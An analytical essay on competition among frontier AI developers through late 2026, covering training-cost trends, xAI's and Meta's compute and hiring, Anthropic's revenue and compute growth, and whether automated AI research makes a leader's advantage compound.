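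Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They did not count the full price of the chips, because a developer can use them again. Instead they estimated how much value the hardware lost during the run, and added electricity:

cost ≈ hardware value × years of use × 0.14 × ln(10) + electricity

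The 0.14 is the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, in powers of ten. Hardware loses value at that rate because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Over a 51-day run, the hardware loses about 4.5% of its value.

By this method, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million. Extending the trend from its release in March 2023 to the start of 2027 gives

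$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $1.1 billion

The two ends of the interval give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models. They found that buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times the cost of the training run. A newcomer has to raise enough to buy the hardware or find a cloud company that already has the chips.

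The best newer figure is for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million chip-hours on H100s and cost $490 million, while the trend predicted about $305 million. But Epoch did not calculate the $490 million in quite the same way as the costs behind the trend. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* values the hardware in xAI's Colossus data center at over $7 billion. Grok 4's chip-hours would occupy 200,000 chips for 51 days, so the 2024 formula gives about $315 million, plus about $40 million for electricity. By that formula, costs grew 2.6-fold a year after GPT-4, close to the forecast.

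Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, while the trend implies 18-fold growth. Developers now publish so little about their training runs that missing data could explain the difference. One of them may already have spent a billion dollars on a single run without outsiders being able to confirm it. Applying Epoch's current growth rate of 3.5-fold a year to GPT-4's $40 million would give $4.7 billion by the start of 2027.

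The final training run is also a small part of the cost of competing. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of the models OpenAI released. Grok 4's run cost about as much as all of those runs together.

### Colossus and Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when GPT-4 was already on the market. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says outsiders told the company that a data center of the size it wanted would take 24 months to build. xAI broke ground in Memphis in May 2024, had the first 100,000 chips running 122 days later, and doubled that number in another 92 days. The local grid could not supply enough power, so xAI ran the site on mobile generators.

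In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Colossus was the world's largest AI data center for 294 days, from 2 September 2024 to 23 June 2025. No site has held the record for that long since. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at some point during that period.

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July, and at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. That estimate fits the 246 million chip-hours only if the chips ran at 56% of their full speed, almost twice the 30% in Epoch's own example. At 30%, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements, from which it derived both figures, are often vague.

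Each model briefly led another ranking. Grok 3 debuted in first place on Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 tied it about two weeks later, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them both on 25 March, so Grok 3 led or shared the lead for about five weeks. Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in July with 73 points, three more than OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5. On ECI, Grok 4 put xAI about a month behind the trend line.

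For a company two years old, this was very fast. It was still well short of what Musk had predicted.

| Date of prediction | What Musk predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The most powerful AI by every metric by December 2024 | Grok 3 arrived seven weeks late and led Arena but not ECI |
| August 2025 | Grok 5 before the end of 2025 | Still unreleased on 10 November 2026 |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Still unreleased on 10 November 2026 |
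| November 2026 | Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Open until February 2027 |

The last prediction, from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, sets a more modest target than the one from 2024, because Opus 5.5 did not lead any of the three yardsticks when Musk made it. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September and the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before Musk's prediction. If Grok 5 only just beats Opus 5.5 in February, it will match a model more than four months old.

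Musk's explanation for the state of Grok 4.8, the next version due, concerns training, data and software more than chips. He said the model had finished pre-training but still needed reinforcement learning. He also said that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the fine-tuning data, and that the company had replaced much of its training software with new code, partly with help from SpaceX's Starlink engineers. (SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the combined AI business is now called SpaceXAI.) xAI had also sought outside help with coding. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first model it trained with Cursor, a maker of programming tools, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

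### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital investments in 2025, about ten times the value of the hardware in Colossus. In July 2024, its best model was about five months behind the ECI frontier. By February 2026, Meta was more than 19 months behind, because Llama 4, released in April 2025, had barely improved on its July 2024 model.

Meta also had an embarrassing result on Arena, where an experimental version of Llama 4 came second but the downloadable version finished outside the top 30 when Arena tested it. The downloadable model, Llama 4 Maverick, was trained with relatively little compute, so its low rank doesn't show that lavish spending failed. It uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard approximation. That is a seventeenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B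 the year before, and about half a percent of Epoch's estimate for Grok 3. Maverick was also trained partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Behemoth, so the total compute behind it was higher, but Meta postponed Behemoth itself.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire, offered them enormous pay, and promised that the lab would have as much compute as any in the industry. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, but he had an interest in making the offers sound absurd, and nobody outside the two companies could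 check the figure.

Even at $100 million, the offers made some sense. Cottier and colleagues put a typical researcher's yearly pay, including shares, at about $330,000, so one such bonus would pay about 300 researchers for a year. But the bonus is only 0.14% of Meta's 2025 capital spending. If half of that spending went to frontier AI, a researcher who made the hardware 0.3% more productive would repay the bonus within a year. That explains why Meta would make such offers, but it doesn't show whether the people it hired were that productive.

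The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after Wang arrived. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among laboratories, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. Muse Spark 1.3 was fourth on Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects.

### What Meta's recovery shows about hiring

The timing and the model's price relative to its score both suggest that the new staff helped. Artificial Analysis listed Meta as one of four laboratories on its cost frontier, meaning that no rival offered an equally good score for less money per task. A company that had only bought more chips would more likely have produced a large model that was expensive to run.

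But Meta also brought in new management and gave the laboratory far more computing power when it made the hires. To isolate the effect of the hires, we would need to know what the old Llama team would have built with the same chips and another year. Llama 4 doesn't show this, because Meta spent so little on training the released version. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.AI, ranked just behind Meta and SpaceXAI without comparable pay or hardware, so a developer could get near third place by other means.

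The case is even weaker evidence about any individual researcher, because Meta hired a whole group. Many came from its rivals and brought knowledge of how those rivals trained their models. Hiring of that kind is a form of copying, which should bring a company close to the leaders quickly, as it did here, but gives little reason to expect the next new method to come from Meta. A forecaster in June 2025 would have been right to expect the hires to return Meta to the top group but, on the evidence to November 2026, wrong or too early to expect them to put it in first place.

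### From spending to usable chips

Part of the money that Meta and xAI spent had not yet affected any model, because large clusters take a long time to build. Epoch AI gives these estimates:

| Investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
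| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 1–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

These figures underlie Epoch's estimate that each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, although in the same essay Epoch also gives eight months and calls four months plausible. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay that until around 2035.

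Growth in the largest data centers has not slowed so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. It estimates that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, 15 times what the first Colossus had 26 months earlier. In its essay on lead times, Epoch expected Hyperion, Meta's planned site in Louisiana, in late 2029 or 2030, but it now estimates January 2028. Companies have kept up the pace partly by starting the next site before the last one has paid off, which Epoch thought investors would be reluctant to fund.

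The developer then needs time to train and release a model on the new chips. Grok 3 came out 168 days after the first Colossus opened, and Grok 4 came out 142 days after xAI doubled it. If five months is typical, hardware that starts running in October should affect the rankings in March.

The other difficulty, which also applies to Google, is that the parent company's other products use many of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. Meta owned around 10% of that computing power, but it used many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's chips were used for frontier AI in mid-2025.

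That split can reverse a forecast. Meta had 2.3 million units and OpenAI had 1.7 million. At 20 ECI points for a tenfold difference in compute, Meta would have been up to 2.6 points ahead if all its units counted, but up to 3.4 points behind if only half did.

The same calculation works for the other companies, with Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 and the ECI scores of 1 September 2026. Google's row includes only the units that Epoch thinks DeepMind uses, slightly under half of the roughly 4 million that Google operates.

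| Company | Units for frontier AI | Largest difference from OpenAI that compute would explain | Actual difference from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 1.9 million | +1 point | −4.4 to −5.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | −5 points | +0.8 |
| xAI | about 0.65 million | −8 points | −4.4 to −5.5 |

Epoch calls its estimates tentative, and they include chips used to answer users' requests. But they make xAI's record look less strange. xAI had the largest data center for most of a year, but its total computing power was still less than half of OpenAI's. It did somewhat better than one would expect from that total. Google's and Anthropic's records are much harder to explain by how many chips they had.

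### Entry without first place, or too little time

One reading of both cases is that money buys a company entry to the leading group and nothing more. xAI needed only about two years from its founding to lead the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta went from Llama 4 to third place in only 17 months, but neither has led for longer than a few weeks. This also limits the conclusion Cottier and colleagues drew from rising costs. Lack of money can keep a company out, but a 2024 list of the best-funded developers would have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and none of them led the September 2026 rankings.

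Alternatively, xAI and Meta may simply have been late and needed more time. If so, they should get closer to the leader as new hardware comes into use.

xAI's lag has grown from about one month in July 2025 to about five in September 2026. Its share of the hardware is probably shrinking too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2.6 times as much computing power as xAI. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued in 2026, OpenAI would finish the year with 6.8 million units, 4.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

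xAI also gave up chips that it could have used. Epoch AI reports that it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, along with part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. As a business decision this worked. In October 2026, Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* reported that SpaceX's AI unit had surprised Wall Street with a quarterly profit, and attributed it to the computing deals in Memphis. But a company that thought a shortage of chips was all that kept it from first place would hardly rent 300,000 of them to a rival. xAI's ability to build quickly was real and it has lasted, since Colossus 2 holds the record now. Other companies' models benefit from it as well.

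Meta fits the second reading better. Its Prometheus data center in Ohio had the computing power of fewer than 100,000 H100s in October 2025 and 760,000 by May 2026. Much of that capacity therefore came too late for Muse Spark. In October 2026 Meta released a stronger model, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder". By late November the model was close behind Google's on Arena.

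The broader indexes are less encouraging for Meta. In late November, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's newest model had caught up with Anthropic's on ECI, while Anthropic's model, at its most expensive setting, still led the Artificial Analysis index. Both companies can also pay for more hardware with their fast-growing revenue. Epoch AI calculates that if they keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples, their combined share will rise from about 20% to 80% within five years. Meta can use its advertising profits to keep up, but waiting won't help it unless its lab's compute or efficiency grows faster than theirs.

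Epoch expected Prometheus to reach a million units in October 2026. If Meta releases models as soon after reaching that capacity as xAI did with Grok 3 and Grok 4, the first models to benefit from that full capacity should appear around March 2027. If Meta then takes the lead on ECI or the Artificial Analysis index, it probably just needed more time. If it is still third with one of the largest data centers in the world and a laboratory almost two years old, the case for the first reading will be much stronger.

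## Anthropic's rise and the forecast that research automation would decide 2026

xAI and Meta spent heavily without taking first place on ECI. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with less computing power than OpenAI, which had led for most of the previous two years. The forecasting company FutureSearch had picked Anthropic at the start of 2026. It expected the race to depend on research automation.

### A forecast that depends on its weights

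FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies on five factors to forecast which will have the best AI systems at the end of the year.

| Factor | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Data | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Compute | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Talent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Research automation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
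| Average | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the author chose Anthropic because talent and research automation seemed more important than the other factors. The article doesn't say how much more important. To find out how much the choice requires, give the first three factors a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of k:

Anthropic: 1 + 5 + 5 + k × (1 + 1) = 11 + 2k

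Google: 2 + 1 + 1 + k × (3 + 3) = 4 + 6k

A lower total is better, so Anthropic ranks first when its total, 11 + 2k, is less than Google's, 4 + 6k, which happens when k is above 1.75. Talent and automation then make up more than 54% of the total weight, compared with 40% when all five factors count equally. The forecast also put Google and OpenAI in "perhaps a tied second place". OpenAI's total, 10 + 4k, equals Google's when k is 3, so a weight of about 3 reproduces the whole forecast. With k at 3, talent and automation make up two thirds of the total weight.

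Those two factors also rank all five companies in the same order. If both reflect one general impression of which company's engineers were doing best, the equal-weight average already counts that impression twice.

Giving data little weight also leads to the same pick. FutureSearch observed that Anthropic had the best model despite having the least data, and took this as strong evidence that data matters less than people think. If the data column is left out and the other four are weighted equally, Anthropic averages 2.0, ahead of Google at 2.25. Anthropic stays ahead as long as data counts for less than a quarter as much as each other factor.

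The compute column was probably wrong. It ranks xAI second and Anthropic last, but Epoch AI later estimated that Anthropic ended 2025 with more computing power than xAI. The threshold for k falls from 1.75 to 1.5 if Anthropic moves up to fourth, and to 1.25 if it moves up to third. Google still wins with equal weights in both cases.

The ranks therefore did not settle the choice between Google and Anthropic, and the author had to use judgement. That judgement compared well with the alternatives available at the time. The equal-weight average favoured Google, as did Polymarket's traders, who in January gave Anthropic a 3.6% chance of leading Arena at the end of March.

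### How the forecast stood in late November

The forecast runs until 31 December, but most of the year's results are in.

| Yardstick | Standing | Latest date | Anthropic first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra level at about 174 | 26 November | Tied |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 | Late November | Yes |
| Arena, text | Google first, Anthropic fifth | 22 November | No |

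Anthropic led alone on ECI for eight days. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, five points above the previous record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* on 26 November that the two companies were still level.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows OpenAI's top model five points above the company's GPT-6 Astra but behind Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models offered the best score for the money at most price levels, but the index doesn't take price into account.

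Anthropic's position on Arena depends on the kind of request. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week to 15 November, Anthropic had five of the top eight text models but none above fourth. In the ranking for building websites and other user interfaces, Fable 5.2 was first and Anthropic had three of the top five.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. SemiAnalysis built the benchmark itself and chose the fields it considers most valuable.

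FutureSearch asked about the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed", which fits the two broad indexes better than Arena. The pick was right on one of those indexes and tied on the other. The forecast included no probabilities, so it can't receive a Brier score. A single release from OpenAI or Google in December could still change the result.

FutureSearch's reasons for picking Anthropic should be judged separately from the pick itself. Anthropic could have come first because of research automation, as FutureSearch expected, or because of its products, its new computing power or a particularly successful model.

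### From OpenAI's scaling research to coding agents

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had guided OpenAI's scaling-law study before GPT-3, became chief executive. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the study, were also among the founders. They took with them much of the conviction about scale that had set OpenAI apart from Google.

Their departure is a good candidate for a contingent event, since they could have stayed. If we remove Anthropic from the record and change nothing else, the frontier on ECI still reaches 174, but eight days later and with OpenAI as the only leader. But much else would have changed over five years. OpenAI would have kept these researchers, but it would not have had a competitor pushing it to release models sooner.

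In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, the investor Dan Niles says that Anthropic focused from the beginning on businesses willing to pay, while OpenAI focused on consumers used to getting internet services free. Anthropic's most important product for businesses was Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which summarises an article in The Economist, says that Claude Code appeared in early 2025 but only took off in 2026. In its account, OpenAI won the stage of competition dominated by chatbots, and Anthropic won the next one, in which coding agents brought in most of the money.

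The focus on coding also shows in benchmark scores. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lee calculated separate versions of ECI for different subjects in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A buyer who wanted a programming assistant could therefore have preferred Anthropic even though OpenAI led the overall index.

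Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026 by charging customers for how much they used Claude, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. An agent that works on a program for hours uses far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot a question, so Anthropic's income grew as customers delegated more work.

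### When would Anthropic's revenue pass OpenAI's?

Companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. If one company earns R times as much as another, and their run rates grow by factors of g₁ and g₂ a year, the smaller one catches up after

t = ln(R) / ln(g₂ / g₁) years

Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, starting when each first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If those trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic's growth seemed to have slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, and at that rate it would overtake OpenAI in December 2026.

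Epoch also noted that both companies were planning for slower growth, about 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI and fourfold or less for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion and Anthropic's was $9 billion, so the ratio R was 2.3. At the planned growth rates, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI about 17 months later, in mid-2027.

Anthropic passed OpenAI much sooner. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March 2026. Anthropic accounted for about $30 billion of that, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI. If both companies grew smoothly during the quarter, their run rates crossed in mid-March at about $24 billion.

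| Forecast | Crossing |
|---|---|
| Epoch, whole trend | August 2026, at $43 billion |
| Epoch, slower recent trend | December 2026 |
| Companies' own growth plans | Mid-2027 |
| Outcome | About March 2026, at $24 billion |

The outcome was inside Epoch AI's interval but close to its early end. Extrapolating recent growth proved too conservative, and adjusting for a slowdown made the forecast worse. Epoch AI had called the extrapolation "aggressive" because companies growing this fast usually slow down. Anthropic's own forecast was further off. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that the company expected sales of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

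Booked revenue followed the same pattern a little later. Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and its second-quarter figure comes from Ekonomim's *Anthropic'ten dev sıçrama*. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so its column relies on The Information's reporting, as cited by Asianet Newsable.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
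|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. Using the same method for both could move the date when Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's by a few weeks or months, but Anthropic would probably still have led since then. OpenAI would have matched Anthropic in the third quarter only if the difference had inflated Anthropic's revenue by 70%.

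Trend extrapolation correctly predicted which company would lead in revenue, although it had done badly at predicting the leader on ECI. Anthropic's revenue was growing about three times as fast as OpenAI's each year, so even a large error in the trend would have affected the predicted date of the crossing more than the predicted winner. On ECI, the companies improve at similar rates, so a single good or bad model can easily reverse their order.

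Extrapolating the latest numbers would favour OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or about 8% a month. OpenAI's rose from about $40 billion in mid-August to about $50 billion in mid-October, or 11% a month. At those rates, OpenAI would catch up with Anthropic in a little over a year. This forecast relies on only two rounded numbers for each company, and OpenAI's recent growth came partly from price discounts. Minval Politika also cites an Anthropic investor who says spending on agents is extremely concentrated among a few customers and their heaviest users, almost always software engineers. Many of those users have begun switching to cheaper models.

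### How revenue bought compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025. Revenue growth then allowed it to catch up. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $47 billion in May, five times its level at the end of 2025. Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

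Its spending in the third quarter can be estimated from its income. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. With revenue of $16.8 billion, this implies compute spending of

$16.8 billion / 1.70 = $9.9 billion

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic was therefore spending roughly 80% as much as OpenAI by the third quarter, or somewhat less if OpenAI's spending rose during the year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds at most 20 ECI points, moving from just over 40% of a rival's compute to 80% adds up to five or six points relative to that rival, a large gain when one or two points often separate the leaders.

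Much of this compute came from Anthropic's competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic signed large expansions of its compute deals with Google and Amazon, and in May it agreed to rent Colossus 1 from xAI. Google is selling Anthropic TPUs in addition to the hundreds of thousands that, according to Kan and colleagues, Anthropic already rented. Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief, told an interviewer that selling chips to a company that competes with Gemini was natural for a "platform company". Google also stands to profit from Anthropic's growth as one of the investors in a $26 billion share placement alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing.

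Each of these suppliers could have refused to sell Anthropic compute. If Google had kept its chips for Gemini and xAI had kept Colossus for Grok, Anthropic would have had the money for compute but fewer places to buy it. A forecaster who extrapolated each company's compute from its own data centers would have missed this transfer. FutureSearch considered xAI's building programme "the story to watch", but expected Colossus to help xAI rather than Anthropic.

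The compute purchases can't explain the start of Anthropic's rise. Fable 5 took the ECI record on 9 June, within weeks of the Colossus deal, and a developer usually needs months to turn new hardware into a model. The hardware could have contributed to Fable 5.2, which came out about six months after the deal. So Anthropic first caught up with less compute than OpenAI had, mainly by using it better, and then bought compute that might help it keep its position. FutureSearch was right that a chip shortage would not hold the company back much, and the shortage also proved temporary.

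Anthropic then made commitments on the assumption that it would keep growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year, well above Anthropic's current annual revenue. The share offering and placement were expected to raise a net $84.6 billion, enough for about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate. A product choice has thus changed the industry's compute trend, which will now depend partly on whether programmers keep paying for Claude.

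### Why research automation could make a lead grow

Revenue already creates one feedback loop: a better model earns more money, which pays for more compute to train a better model. Research automation could add a faster one. If models can do AI research, the company with the best model also has the best automated researchers, so it improves faster than its rivals and its lead grows.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and the speed-up increases from there. By 2027, the company has 15–20% of the world's advanced compute. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's real share at 10–15% at the end of 2025.

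When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that models were regularly overtaking one another and that the field was becoming more diverse, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, defended its focus on a single leader. He expected strong returns to scale and thought that "winner-take-all dynamics will intensify" once AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, so that small companies would struggle to compete with giant data centers. FutureSearch, which contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, applied the same reasoning to real companies and concluded that having the best feedback loop would determine which one led.

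A simple model shows what has to be true for this to happen. Suppose each point of a company's lead on ECI lets it gain c extra points a year on its rivals, while copying lets the rivals close a fraction of the gap at rate q. The lead then changes as

lead after t years = initial lead × e^((c − q) × t)

The lead grows only if c is larger than q, meaning that automation helps the leader more than copying helps everyone else.

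If a developer leads by five points, and a model 14 points better (about a year's progress) makes research 50% faster, then c is 0.5 and the lead grows to 8.2 points in a year without copying. If copying alone would also halve any gap in six months, q is about 1.4 and the lead shrinks to about 2 points instead. To overcome copying at that speed, each year's worth of progress would have to make research about 2.4 times as fast.

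Nobody has measured c or q directly, though the fast spread of reasoning models suggests that q can be high. A company that automates its research can still lose its discoveries when employees leave or rivals train on its outputs. But copying could slow if companies stop releasing their best models or become much better at keeping secrets.

### How much research AI did in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so the shares are uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. The company also found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

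These two findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose Claude saved all the human time on the work it led. The same researchers could then do 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. But in the AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times more research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. If that relationship is a power law, its exponent is ln(25) / ln(1,000), or 0.47, which gives

speed-up = 1.35^0.47 = 1.15

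Progress would be 15% faster, or about two extra ECI points a year. Claude would have to take over about 77% of the work to double the speed of progress this way. The estimate could be too high, since people still have to supervise Claude. It could also be too low, since a company can run far more copies of a model than it has researchers and test ideas that researchers wouldn't otherwise have time for.

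Tests of other office research also suggest that models still need a lot of supervision. Epoch gave models tasks from its own work, which includes designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. AI companies can check many coding experiments automatically, so automation may be further along in that work than in Epoch's.

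Anthropic was not the only company with this capability. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public after rating it "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules. If both companies' models speed up research by similar amounts, the frontier moves faster and neither company's lead grows. Google had been third in FutureSearch's automation ranking, but in October Epoch AI scored its Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Fable 5.1 and closer to the frontier than any Google model since February.

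### Did progress speed up?

Fable 5.2 was about two and a half months ahead of Epoch AI's September trend line, which reaches about 168 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the November edition of ECI, but that edition rates GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than in Lee's comparison. Fable 5.2's score therefore corresponds to about 171 on the older scale, three points above the line. Epoch AI said that AI contributions to research could be accelerating progress but called the score "just one data point".

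OpenAI has published another sign of faster progress. Parekh describes an internal series that measures how badly each of the company's base models predicts text, as the loss in the scaling laws does. By his reading of OpenAI's chart, the measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely changed until the end of 2025. In 2026 it dropped to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The fall in 2026 was about five times the total fall over the previous three years.

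Research automation is one possible cause, but OpenAI may simply have returned to larger pre-training runs after relying on reasoning methods for two years. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that the company had solved its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model. OpenAI's numbers also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because each company measures prediction on its own data, and the measure doesn't capture improvements in reasoning.

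Another approach is to compare Anthropic's rate of improvement with OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic's best model was 1.2 ECI points behind OpenAI's. In late May, it was about four points behind, and by mid-November the companies were level. Anthropic therefore gained 1.2 points on OpenAI in the nine months from February, or four points in the less than six months from late May. Relative to the normal rate of 14 points a year, it improved about 11% faster from February and 60% faster from May. Its extra compute could account for several points by itself, so neither number isolates the effect of automation.

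The timing of the gain also fits poorly with a gradual feedback loop, because most of it came in the twelve days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic presented Fable 5 as a different class of model, which it called Mythos, so the jump probably reflects the release of a larger or differently trained model that had been in preparation for months. Automation may have helped build it, but a compounding advantage should have kept widening afterwards, and instead OpenAI retook the lead with its next flagship.

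### What a compounding lead would look like

Faster progress alone doesn't confirm that automation makes leads grow. The table shows how a compounding lead would differ from general acceleration and from no acceleration.

| | Lead in points | Time rivals need to match a record | Who sets the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads compound | Grows | Gets longer | The same company repeatedly |
| Everyone accelerates | Roughly constant | Gets shorter | Can change |
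| No acceleration | Roughly constant | Stays the same | Can change |

The results from 2026 look most like the middle row. Fable 5 held the ECI record for 86 days before OpenAI passed it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later the same month, and in October it shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, although Epoch AI now gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Fable 5.2 after eight days. OpenAI must have started building that model long before Fable 5.2 came out, so it was at most slightly behind Anthropic, despite Anthropic's supposed advantage in automation.

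Three intervals are too few to establish a trend, and they depend on when companies choose to release. The evidence for compounding would be stronger if one company set three or four records in a row, each by a larger margin, and its rivals took longer to match each one. The pattern should appear on both ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, and continue after allowing for any growth in the leader's share of compute. If Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research and OpenAI or Google still matches Anthropic's new models within weeks, the claim that automation decides the race will be hard to defend.

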